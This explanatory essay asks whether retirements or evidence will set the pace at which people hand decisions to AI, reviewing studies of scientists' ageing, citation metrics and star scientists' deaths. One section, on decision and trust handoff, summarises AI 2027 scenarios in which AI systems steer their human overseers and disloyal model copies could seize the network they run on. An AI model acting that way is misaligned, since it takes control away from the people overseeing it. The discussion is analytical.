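# Will generational turnover rather than evidence set the pace of handing decisions to AI?

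## What does it mean to say that turnover, not evidence, sets the pace?

Planck's principle is the claim that new ideas prevail because their opponents die and a generation familiar with the ideas replaces them. It is named after Max Planck, the German physicist who founded quantum theory, and is best known in a paraphrase, "science advances one funeral at a time." Historians and sociologists have debated it as a claim about scientific theories, but it also bears on the handing of decisions to AI. Many doctors, programmers and officials learned their work before they could ask a machine what to do. If Planck was right about people in general, good evidence that AI decides better will do little to persuade them, and the handover will wait until they retire.

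### Planck's remark and Kuhn's use of it

Planck made the remark in his *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949), after describing a dispute about heat. In the 1890s he argued that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one differs in kind from a weight sinking to the ground, because nothing can completely undo the flow of heat. Wilhelm Ostwald and other proponents of an approach called energetics held that the two processes were perfectly alike. Planck believed he had a conclusive proof, but his arguments "fell on deaf ears" against the authority of men like Ostwald and Ernst Mach. He concluded that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

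The English version of Planck's remark is harsher than the German. Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints the two together, and the German verb "pflegt" limits the claim to what usually happens. A longer passage, which the University of St Andrews' *Quotations* page also credits to the autobiography, is just as guarded, saying that an innovation "rarely" converts its opponents.

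Planck's own story fits the lesson rather badly. By his account, his view of heat won through Ludwig Boltzmann's argument, which derived the one-way behaviour of heat from the motion of atoms. Planck called his own contribution superfluous, and he named no opponent whose death had made the difference. He also changed his own mind. He was somewhat hostile to atomic theory during the dispute, but in 1900 he used Boltzmann's reasoning to make sense of his new law of radiation.

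A few pages after the famous remark, Planck's autobiography describes how colleagues received his radiation law. He presented the formula in Berlin on 19 October 1900. Heinrich Rubens checked it against his own measurements that night and reported the next morning that they agreed. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim at first thought they had found discrepancies, but withdrew the objection when these turned out to come from a calculation error. The law won these colleagues over without a change of generation, perhaps because it gave numbers that someone with the right apparatus could check overnight, while the dispute over heat was largely about how to think.

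In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck's remark alongside a passage in which Darwin gave up on convincing experienced naturalists and looked to the young ones. Kuhn added that Copernicus had few converts for almost a century after his death, and that the chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory. He argued that no proof could have forced such people to change their minds, because a field's paradigm (his word for its shared theories, methods and model problems) shapes what its members count as a problem and as a solution. He also thought their stubbornness was useful, because confidence that the old framework will solve its problems keeps scientists working on it long enough to discover where it fails.

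Kuhn did not go as far as Planck. Some older scientists may hold out indefinitely, he wrote, but "most of them can be reached in one way or another". His most dramatic example is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson, then an opponent, worked out that the theory implied a white spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk, which seemed absurd. Fresnel produced the spot, and French resistance to the theory collapsed. Kuhn thought such cases extremely rare. Usually, arguments win people over a few at a time, and death removes the last holdouts after most scientists have already been persuaded.

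### Conversion and turnover

Planck and Kuhn disagree about how much each of two processes contributes to change. In *conversion*, a group's average changes because its existing members change their minds or their practice. In *generational turnover*, also known as cohort replacement, the average changes because older members leave and younger ones enter. A *cohort* is the set of people who were born, or entered a profession, in the same period. An *incumbent* is a person established in a field or post, whose standing rests on existing methods.

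Suppose two of the ten doctors in a hospital department follow a computer program's advice on drug doses, and ten years later seven do. If the same ten doctors still work there, five have changed their practice, and the whole rise is conversion. If five of the doubters have retired and been replaced by five newcomers who trained with the program, no individual has changed, and the whole rise is turnover. Because the totals are the same either way, researchers can divide a rise between the two only by following the same people, or the same cohorts, from one date to the next.

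### How a decision passes to AI

Planck was writing about belief, but a handover is a matter of practice, and people don't always act on what they believe. A doctor may think the program is better than she is and still overrule it because she will answer for any mistake. A colleague may distrust it but follow it because the hospital insists. A handover therefore depends on *deference*, which means acting on another's judgement without working the question out for oneself.

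Deference to AI tends to grow in steps. A doctor first uses an AI program to look up, say, an interaction between two drugs. Then she asks it for a dose, considers the answer and usually accepts it. After some months of good answers, she approves its doses out of habit. Eventually she stops deciding, even if she still signs the form.

Engineers have long graded such arrangements. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. A recent scale for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate them with a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United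 States:

- As an *operator*, the user plans the research and calls on the agent for a search term or a summary.
- As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user comments and asks for changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
- As an *approver*, the user needs to act only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, in the wording of *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales.
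- As an *observer*, the user can watch while the agent makes every decision.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice its developers make, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. If this is right, the quality of AI does not by itself determine how much people let it decide, and the pace of the handover also depends on people and organisations.

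The scale describes what a design allows, but people can hand over more than that out of habit. Suppose the dosing program requires a doctor to sign for every dose. She is formally in charge, but if she signs two hundred a day without reading them, she has stopped deciding, and neither the software nor the hospital's records will show when that happened. The handover can also be reversed. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on what would follow if AIs took over a society's important decisions, treats a return of those decisions to humans as likely enough that people should preserve their own decision-making institutions.

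### Decision handoff and trust handoff

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "handover". In a *decision handoff*, AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. In a *trust handoff*, people put AI in a position to do serious harm and rely on it choosing not to.

Kokotajlo's small example of a decision handoff is a programmer who gives Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a general goal and accepts whatever it proposes unless it looks crazy at a two-second glance. The large example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI systems far more intelligent than any human still obey a human oversight committee. When the AIs negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts, the committee agrees, because every time it objected before, the AI patiently explained why the humans were wrong.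 Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would learn more by studying the vizier.

The small example of a trust handoff is again a programmer, who has let Claude write most of a codebase and would not notice if it had inserted a security hole. In the large example, also from *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of one model help secure the network they run on while designing their successor. If they are disloyal, the company is lost, and quite possibly the rest of the world too.

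A trust handoff can come well before a decision handoff. Executives and politicians may still be arguing and giving orders, and the AI may still be carrying them out, months after it became able to overthrow them. For the decision handoff to come first, AIs would have to decide everything while safeguards still kept them from seizing power, which Kokotajlo finds hard to picture. Both handoffs come in degrees. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as the point where people rely on AI for everything and have no safeguards that would hold if it turned against them, and notes that people may reach it on some tasks long before others. Some cases are also hard to classify. A reader of Kokotajlo's post asked about a president who makes every decision personally, but from briefings written by an AI.

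The sharpest objection in that discussion came from Onni, who writes the blog *Words of What Could Be*, and mainly concerned trust handoff. Kokotajlo had suggested that humanity might avoid a trust handoff by having AIs watch one another, but had also listed this as a mild form of trust handoff. Onni pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. It also seems unlikely that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. Without an agreed threshold, a forecast that the handoff will happen in a given year cannot turn out wrong. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks, and how far power is concentrated in one AI. Kokotajlo admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with the terms and agreed that they should be easier to measure, but denied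 that they were unfalsifiable.

The objection seems right about dates. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a safety plan for a leading AI company, the planners want a deliberate handoff but guess that companies will drift into one as humans become too slow to follow events. Decision handoff is easier to observe, since one can at least count how often people change what the AI proposes. It also consists largely of many people's working habits, so retirement could plausibly set its pace. But a handful of executives can bring about a trust handoff by giving a system access to something important, regardless of everyone else's age.

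### Three rival accounts

A factor sets the pace of a change if more of that factor would speed up the change and more of anything else would make little difference. Three main factors could set the pace of handing decisions to AI.

If evidence sets the pace, people defer to AI once they have good reason to, and acceptance should rise at all ages soon after strong results. If a careful trial showed that the program's doses harmed fewer patients, most departments would rely on it more within a few years, mainly because doctors who were there before the trial had changed their practice. A weak or mixed result would produce little change.

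If turnover sets the pace, the same trial hardly changes practice. Incumbents have spent decades acquiring a skill that the program makes less valuable, which makes them inclined to doubt results in its favor. Each cohort keeps roughly the practice it started with, so age gaps persist and the average changes only as people leave. A wave of early retirements would speed up the handover, and a higher retirement age would slow it down.

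The remaining account is that institutions and incentives set the pace, through what people are allowed to do, what they earn by doing it and what others can blame them for. Acceptance could then stay flat for years while evidence accumulates, and jump at all ages when rules, prices or liability change. An insurer might stop paying for doses that doctors work out by hand, or a court might hold a hospital liable for ignoring the program. We would also expect neighbouring countries with different rules to accept AI decisions at different times, even if their doctors are similar in age and read the same journals.

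One of these accounts can be mistaken for another. A regulator may rewrite a rule because a trial was convincing, or because the official who had blocked it retired. In the second case the figures would jump suddenly at all ages, as the institutional account predicts, even though the long delay was due to turnover in a single office. It therefore helps to ask who had to be persuaded, or had to retire, before the change could happen. AI adds a difficulty that Planck did not face. The systems being judged keep improving, so a doctor who had good reasons to turn down an earlier program has not necessarily rejected the current one.

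The most common evidence in this argument, a survey showing that younger people use or trust AI more than older people do, settles very little on its own. Suppose that in some profession 60 percent of the youngest third defer to the AI program, along with 40 percent of the middle third and 20 percent of the oldest, for an average of 40 percent. Suppose also that thirteen years then pass, about a third of a career.

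The same initial survey could lead to any of four histories. In the first, each cohort keeps its habits and 80 percent of the newcomers defer, so the figures become 80, 60 and 40, from youngest to oldest. The average rises to 60 without anyone changing, and the gap stays as wide as before. In the second, the original gap reflected seniority, and people grow warier as they take on responsibility, so the figures stay at 60, 40 and 20 and the average does not move. In the third, the older doctors were only slower to hear of the evidence, and everyone reaches 80 within a few years. In the fourth, the older doctors deferred less because they carried the legal responsibility for the dose, and the gap closes in the month the hospital takes over that responsibility.

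An age gap has some bearing on the question because turnover can change average behavior only if newcomers behave differently from the people who leave. Planck's account needs such a gap, but the gap is far from sufficient to establish it. Testing the account further requires following the same cohorts through a change in the evidence or the rules to see whose behavior shifted.

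## Do scientists resist new ideas as they age?

Historians and sociologists have tested Planck's principle by choosing a theory that eventually won acceptance, working out when each scientist accepted it, and comparing those dates with the scientists' ages. In most of these tests, older scientists were somewhat slower to accept the theory, but age explained little of the variation in timing, and in the best-documented case the older scientists accepted it first. More recent studies use the citation records of millions of careers and find clear changes with age, though it is harder to say whether those changes amount to resistance.

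### Evolution, oxygen and moving continents

Hull, Tessner and Diamond, in *Planck's Principle* (1978), studied how British scientists received the theory of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most had accepted evolution by 1869, and ten years is much too short for one generation of scientists to replace another. Among those who accepted it by then, a scientist's age in 1859 made no difference to how soon he did so. The few who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than the earlier converts, which fits Planck's view that older scientists resist new ideas.

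McCann's study of the chemical revolution covered papers written between 1760 and 1795, when chemists were taking up Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning consumes oxygen. Over the whole period, younger authors used the theory more. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and younger authors began to use the theory more than older ones only after 1785, when most of the community was already converting. McCann also argued that British scientists of every age accepted the theory more slowly than the French because the British community was growing older while the French one was growing younger. If so, older chemists slowed the younger ones' acceptance too. But comparing the two countries can't establish this, because they differed in many other ways, including that Lavoisier lived in France.

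Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, studied economic historians' acceptance of cliometrics, a movement that brought economic theory and statistics into their field. Year of birth had a statistically significant effect on whether scholars accepted the approach, but it explained less than 10 percent of the variance. Diamond also mentioned that the results of David Levy's unpublished study of a theory of inflation went against Planck's principle.

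Even if age explains less than 10 percent of the variance in acceptance, the gap between old and young can be large enough for everyone in a field to notice. Suppose half the members are old and half are young, and 65 percent of the young accept a new method, against 35 percent of the old. Age then explains only 9 percent of the variance, because so many people disagree with others of their own age. Diamond's result therefore leaves room for a real difference between generations, but it also means that a scholar's age is a poor guide to what that scholar will accept.

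Peter Messeri ran the most detailed of these tests, in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988). Until the 1960s most geologists believed that the earth's crust does not move sideways, whereas plate tectonics holds that it consists of large plates that slide slowly over the layer beneath. Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to work on the assumption that the crust moves. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and in 1964 the difference was twenty-three years. In 1966 and 1967, findings from the sea floor, the earth's magnetism and earthquakes convinced many geologists. The age gap then narrowed and finally reversed, so that those who had adopted the theory were on average younger than those who had not. By the early 1970s the great majority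 had adopted it.

The early averages come from only a few converts. They also measure what people were willing to publish, so a young geologist who privately believed in moving continents but wrote nothing about it would count as a holdout. That makes the result less informative about belief, though still informative about practice.

Geologists had met a similar idea long before, when Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift. In the 1920s his critics attacked him so fiercely that the idea stayed in disrepute for decades. Generational turnover did not end the opposition. Most of those critics must have retired or died by the early 1960s, but their successors still rejected sideways movement until the new measurements came in. The critics of the 1920s also had a reasonable complaint, because Wegener had no plausible explanation of what could push a continent.

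Messeri pointed out that age hardly separated the two sides in Planck's own dispute about heat either. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, on the winning side, was fourteen years older. Planck's view won general acceptance in little more than ten years, judging by his rather sketchy dates.

Levin, Stephan and Walker returned to the subject in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), and the philosopher Brad Wray has since called the principle "a myth", as quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities. The tests don't support so strong a claim, because each starts from a theory that was eventually accepted and so would miss any good idea that senior scientists had permanently suppressed.

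### Why a senior scientist may have less to lose

Diamond set out to test an economic reason why older scientists might be slower to adopt new methods, which is that they have less time to benefit from learning them. If a method takes two years to learn, a scientist with thirty years left to work has twenty-eight in which to benefit, while one with five years left has three. The older scientist may be open-minded and still decide that the method isn't worth the trouble.

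Messeri added that scientists who adopt a theory while most of their field rejects it can lose a job, a grant or their reputation. In 1962, a young geologist depended for all three on people who thought moving continents absurd, whereas an established professor was secure enough to risk being wrong. Messeri therefore predicted that middle-aged and senior scientists would be the first to take up a controversial theory. Once the theory is respectable, adopting it carries little risk, and younger scientists move faster because they have less invested in the old one. The geologists he studied followed this pattern, as did McCann's chemists two centuries earlier.

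If Messeri is right, the age gap depends on the stage a change has reached. The same could be true of letting AI decide. While colleagues think relying on a dosing program is lazy or reckless, a senior doctor with a secure post can do so with less risk to their career than a trainee, whose supervisor will ask how she arrived at the dose. Once everyone uses the program, trainees may well be quicker to trust it. Two surveys of the same hospital a few years apart could then find opposite age gaps. Retirements in the first years would also slow the change, an effect Planck did not expect, because they would remove the people freest to experiment.

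### Older references and more criticism

Researchers had long disagreed about how age affects scientific creativity. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) describes one tradition, going back to the sociologist Robert Merton, in which scientists become more productive and influential as they rise through the hierarchy. In a rival line of work, young scientists do better because they look at problems afresh. Part of the trouble is that creativity is hard to measure, while the works a scientist cites are much easier to count.

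The preprint *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) followed about 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the works they cited rose from eight years at the start of a career to twelve years after four decades, or by about one month per year. The rise appeared in all eleven fields compared. It was steepest in mathematics, at about seven weeks per year, and gentlest in medicine, at a little over two weeks. Scientists who succeeded early also shifted towards old literature faster than those who succeeded late.

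*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, which the same authors published with Yiling Lin in *Science* in May 2026, found the one-month rate again and called it the nostalgia effect. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper a scientist cites most over a career typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. Lingfei Wu, a co-author, admitted that he now recommends twenty-year-old papers on network theory to his students.

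An increase of one month a year in the average age of a scientist's references is small. If she stopped reading on the day of her first paper and kept citing the same works, her references would age by twelve months a year, going from an average of eight years old to forty-eight over a forty-year career. The actual average at the end of such a career is twelve years. Older scientists do lag, but they keep up with most of the movement in their field by replacing what they cite, which is a form of conversion.

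Stubbornness may not explain the remaining lag. In an interview for Steimer (2026), *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, another of the authors, compared senior scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits. He said famous scholars come under pressure to return to the work that made them famous. Administration and reviewing also take up time they might have spent reading new work. In Cui and colleagues' preprint, scientists who worked with younger co-authors, changed institutions or took up new topics cited more recent work than those who did not. Some of that difference is surely due to the kind of person who likes to move, but it still suggests that a scientist's circumstances have some effect on how fast their references age.

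The preprint also tests hostility more directly. A language-processing program sorted about 236 million citations by purpose, and the researchers counted those labelled "compare or contrast", about 8 percent of the total, as critical. The share of a scientist's papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty years. Critical citations also went disproportionately to authors younger than the critic, a pattern that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the same citations at random among papers.

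But a citation that contrasts two results isn't necessarily an attack. "Our estimate is higher than theirs" would count as critical under this scheme, and a scientist with thirty years of results has more to compare. Cui and colleagues used a stricter definition in the 2026 paper. An annotator marked which of 20,000 sentences challenged or questioned the cited work or took a different view of it. A second annotator checked samples along the way, and two senior scientists who reviewed 100 of the labels found 89 percent of them correct. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 sentences were critical. If only 8 percent were, as in the preprint, someone who marked every sentence as not critical would have been right 92 percent of the time.

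Even with perfect labels, we would not know whether the younger authors deserved the criticism. Experienced people ought to find more mistakes. The evidence supports only the claim that scientists criticize other people's work more often as they get older, and that the work is often by someone younger.

### How the disruption index works

In the *Science* paper, Cui and colleagues studied 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, measuring career age in years since first publication. The paper's best-known result is that *novelty* rises with career age, while *disruption* falls. A paper is novel in their sense if it draws on areas of research that earlier papers had not connected. It is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on, as if it had made that older work unnecessary.

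The disruption index puts a number on this. For a given paper, one looks at all the later papers that cite it, or cite anything in its list of references, and sorts them into three groups:

- *A* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- *C* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

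The index is then D = (A − B) / (A + B + C), and runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose a chemist publishes a paper, and ten later papers cite it or at least one of its references. Five cite her paper but none of its references, two cite her paper and one of its references, and three cite only the references. Her score is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3. If ten more papers then cite one of her references, a popular textbook, and their writers have never heard of her paper, her score halves to 3 / 20, or 0.15, even though nobody who uses her work treats it any differently.

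A paper's novelty is fixed at publication because it depends only on what the author cited, whereas its disruption depends on what other people cite afterwards. Senior scientists tend to cite their many earlier papers, and anyone who cites a professor's new paper is likely to cite one or two of the well-known old ones as well. Each time this happens, the citation falls in group B and lowers the disruption score. Some of the decline in disruption with age could therefore come from reputation alone.

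Among the study's 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, about a quarter produced a paper in the most disruptive tenth early in their careers, and the probability fell sharply with career age in all seven broad fields. Wu told Pittwire that older people "are just creative differently". Evans told Steimer more bluntly that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", which is hard to reconcile with his own finding that their references age by only one month a year.

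Two other studies are consistent with the *Science* paper. Baten (2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners produce more disruptive papers, whatever their size. Irving's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* reports on an analysis of millions of biomedical publications, which found that the average researcher's impact fell by one-half to two-thirds over a career.

### What is wrong with the index

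In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, the sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that all such results rest on an assumption nobody has justified: that when authors cite a paper but not its references, they do so because the paper has replaced those earlier works. People also cite to persuade a reader, to signal which school they belong to, or to point to a convenient example, so a change in what they cite may not mean that newer work has replaced older work.

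Larrègue and Gingras also show that a paper can get a high disruption score from only three later papers. If two cite it but none of its references, and one cites both, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. In *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), which covers 41 million articles, a score above 0.3 was enough to put a paper in the top 1 percent. Unless researchers also require a minimum number of citations, an obscure paper can rank among the most disruptive. Deng, Gu and colleagues likewise note in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that highly disruptive papers are often not milestones and may have very few citations.

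In their *Science* paper, Cui and colleagues reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States or Britain. Larrègue and Gingras took the same data and labelled the countries that the original chart had left unnamed. Iraq came first, with 57.5 percent of its papers scoring above zero for disruption, and Nigeria second, with 56 percent. India was 26th, at 34.3 percent, and China 66th, at 26.9 percent. Age can't explain why China ranks so far below Iraq and Nigeria, because the average career age in all three is between 5.2 and 5.5 years.

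They suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently. For example, a Nigerian agronomist might build on well-known American studies, and later Nigerian authors might cite her instead of those studies because they work with the same soils and crops as she does. Her paper would look disruptive even though it overturned nothing. The ten highest-ranking countries averaged 2,608 authors each, while the ten lowest-ranking averaged 40,348.

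This damages the comparison of countries and any claim that the index identifies revolutions in Kuhn's sense, but it does less harm to the finding about careers. Cui and colleagues followed individuals, most of whom presumably stayed in one country and one field, so national citation habits should affect a scientist's early and late papers about equally. Larrègue and Gingras would reply that citation habits also change over a career, and that the pull of a senior scientist's own well-known papers is one example.

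The data behind the index are also disputed. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk used a version of the index to argue that science as a whole had become much less disruptive since 1945. Three years later *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues alongside a reply from Park and colleagues, but the exchange didn't settle the matter, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). Holst and colleagues attribute much of the decline to papers for which the database holds no references. Such a paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited, because the database lists no references that later papers could also cite.

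That dispute is about calendar time, but it could affect the results on age. In records that end in 2020, anyone with a forty-year career began publishing by 1980. If databases were missing more references from older papers, a scientist's early work would look more disruptive than it was, unless researchers compared each paper only with others from the same year.

### Older fields and the end of compulsory retirement

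If individuals slow down with age, a field with many older members might slow down as a whole. In the 2022 preprint, Cui and colleagues measured how quickly a field's keywords changed from year to year. Topics turned over more slowly in fields with a larger share of scientists more than twenty years into their careers. To see which came first, the researchers tested whether the share of older scientists helped predict the next year's turnover, and the reverse. In most fields, the share of older scientists was the better predictor. In biology, turnover predicted the share at least as well, as one would expect if young people avoid stale fields. The researchers said they could not identify the cause.

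Until 1994, universities in the United States could require professors to retire at 70. The change in the law that ended this allowed something closer to an experiment. Cui and colleagues compared the age of the references in American and British papers before and after the change, and concluded that it had caused American scientists to cite older literature.

Larrègue and Gingras found this unconvincing. The estimated effect is only about 0.3 years, and it is statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999. When they extended the series, they saw no break after 1994. References had been getting older in both countries for decades. Their average age in the Web of Science publication database for 1995 to 2024 was 9.9 years in Britain and 10 in the United States. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none of them scores higher on disruption than the United States.

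The timing is a less serious objection. Professors who stay on past 70 accumulate year by year, so we would expect the effect to become visible only after four or five years. The size is harder to explain. At one month per career year, an extra three and a half months would require the average American author's career to lengthen by about three and a half years relative to the British within five years. A few professors in their early seventies could not have produced that increase through their own references, so they would have had to change what everyone else cites.

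The *Science* paper does contain some evidence of such influence. According to Pittwire, it compared preprints with their published versions, looked at patterns within research groups, and found that older researchers push younger colleagues towards older literature. But the longer series are strong evidence against a lasting effect of the 1994 change. If keeping older professors in their posts had steadily aged American science, the two countries should have diverged, and in the Web of Science they did not.

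### Scientists who keep starting again

Wu used the index again in a later study that complicates the story about age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) examines why some scientists keep producing disruptive work late in life. The researchers found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as the number of papers raised to a power β, and they measured β for individual scientists. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, β was 0.72, so each doubling of his papers multiplied his fields by about 1.65. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, β was 0.23, so each doubling multiplied his fields by only 1.17.

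The authors then compared the quarter of scientists with the highest β, whom they called generalists, with the quarter with the lowest, whom they called specialists. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of a paper landing in the most disruptive 5 percent fell with age in every group. But it was always higher for generalists, who at the end of their careers were about as disruptive as specialists were at the beginning. Generalists were also less attached to the literature of their student years, but they published fewer papers a year throughout their careers.

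If the index is sound, the difference between generalists and specialists is as large as the effect of an entire career. A scientist who enters a new field becomes a beginner again, so changing fields may produce some of the openness to new ideas that Planck expected to come only as older scientists died. Lin and colleagues also found that generalists became rarer over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines they studied, and they suspect that hiring and promotion reward specialists. If so, institutions are partly responsible for a decline that looks like an effect of ageing.

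This evidence also calls for caution because scientists who move between fields were not randomly assigned to do so and may have been unusual from the start. The index may also overstate how disruptive their work is. A newcomer tends to cite work from the old field, which people in the new field have no reason to cite. They cite only the newcomer's paper, so it scores as disruptive.

The age pattern reverses when only lasting disruption is counted. Wang Fang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports on an October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than forty years. The study used the disruption index to find highly disruptive papers, then checked whether later work had displaced them in turn. Highly disruptive papers became rarer with age, as in the earlier studies, but papers whose disruption lasted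 became more common, rising from about 1 percent at the start of a career to about 2.2 percent after forty years.

Experts Wang quotes warn against taking this as proof that age improves scientists. Senior researchers attract more citations, press coverage and funding, which may keep attention on their papers. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University pointed out that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper for strategic reasons, in which case readers can't tell from the list of authors who had the idea. The same problem affects every study that infers creativity from names on papers.

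### Three claims about older scientists

People who quote Planck often confuse three claims: that older scientists produce different work, that they accept new ideas later, and that they stop others from pursuing new ideas. Einstein's career shows that the first two can be true of a scientist without the third. He transformed physics in his twenties, but later he searched in vain for a unified theory and criticised quantum mechanics, which most physicists accepted. He did not stop them from pursuing it, and Cui and colleagues remark that the paradoxes he posed against quantum mechanics ended up strengthening it, because physicists later observed some of them.

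The citation studies mainly measure the work scientists produce rather than their willingness to adopt new ideas. A geologist who wrote no disruptive papers after 40 could still have been among the first to adopt plate tectonics at 60, and Messeri's early converts were of roughly that seniority. The difference matters for handing decisions to AI because a doctor only has to decide whether to follow a dosing program, not invent one, and the disruption index doesn't measure that kind of decision.

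Hull, McCann, Diamond and Messeri tested whether older scientists accept new ideas later than younger ones. If they do, retirements speed up change, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier hypothetical, 65 percent of younger scientists and 35 percent of older ones accept an idea. If younger scientists then replaced older ones in a tenth of the field's positions, acceptance would rise by three percentage points.

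Obstruction would work differently, because one professor who controls grants, posts and journals can hold up dozens of people who are already persuaded. The professor's departure would release them all at once, whatever their ages. Messeri considered it exceedingly rare for an ageing elite to delay a whole community, and a reviewer's request to cite another old paper does not prevent publication. But counting converts by age is a poor way to detect obstruction, because the people held back may never appear among the converts. A better way is to study what happens to a field when one of its leading scientists suddenly dies.

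## Do leading scientists hold a field back while they remain in it?

When a leading life scientist dies, researchers who never worked with that person publish more in the areas the scientist led, and many of the additional papers become influential. This is the best evidence that eminent scientists hold others back while they are alive. It only partly supports Planck's claim that new ideas win as their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them, because the effect is modest and the people who move in are mostly established scientists from other areas, not a new generation. Machine learning changed much more after 2012, while its established researchers were still working.

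### Measuring the effect of a death

The evidence on deaths comes mainly from the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied *star scientists*, the small elite of a field as measured by funding, citations, patents or honours. In the American life sciences, 12,935 people met their criteria, about 5 percent of the profession. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. These 452 scientists had on average written 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

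Azoulay and colleagues chose not to study scientific revolutions. They accepted that tests of Planck's principle on great theories had found little support for it, and suspected that once a revolution is under way, anyone who ignored it would lose too much. In ordinary research, no single finding settles which questions are worth asking, so a leader's preferences may have more influence.

To measure how a star scientist's death affects a field, the researchers first had to define the field's boundaries. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. For each one, a PubMed program used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to it in subject, and the researchers treated each resulting set as a subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist in San Francisco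 who died of cancer in 2003, had twelve such papers, and one of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, led to 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. The program ignores who cites whom and who works with whom, so a paper by someone with no connection to the star counts as much as one by a collaborator.

Research topics go in and out of fashion, so a subfield may grow or shrink after a star's death for unrelated reasons. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched these subfields with 31,142 others whose star was still alive. Each matched subfield started from a paper published in the same journal and year as its counterpart's, with a similar number of authors and citations and a star author of similar age.

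They then used a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares the change in the bereaved subfields with the change in the matched ones. Suppose people who never worked with the star write 100 papers before the death and 87 afterwards in the bereaved subfields, and 100 before and 80 afterwards in the matched ones. Output falls in both, but 87 is almost 9 percent more than 80, so the death has raised output by almost 9 percent compared with what we would otherwise expect. The real figures follow a similar pattern. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but non-collaborators' activity declined more slowly where the star had died. The method works only if the two groups were moving in parallel before the death, and they were.

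### Who moved in

Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent in the bereaved subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the two changes should combine to a rise of about 5 percent. The measured rise is 5.2 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 11 percent. NIH grants followed much the same pattern.

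The 8.6 percent rise is small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about three papers a year in an average subfield, so the rise amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. The average star had nearly seven subfields, so each star's death was followed by roughly two extra papers a year in total. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

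The effect grew year by year, however, and after five years the non-collaborators' extra papers fully made up for those the co-authors no longer wrote. Judged by citations, these papers were also unusually good. Non-collaborators' output did not rise in the least cited quarter of the biomedical literature, but it rose by 13 percent between the 75th and 95th citation percentiles, by 26 percent between the 95th and 99th, and by 38 percent in the top 1 percent.

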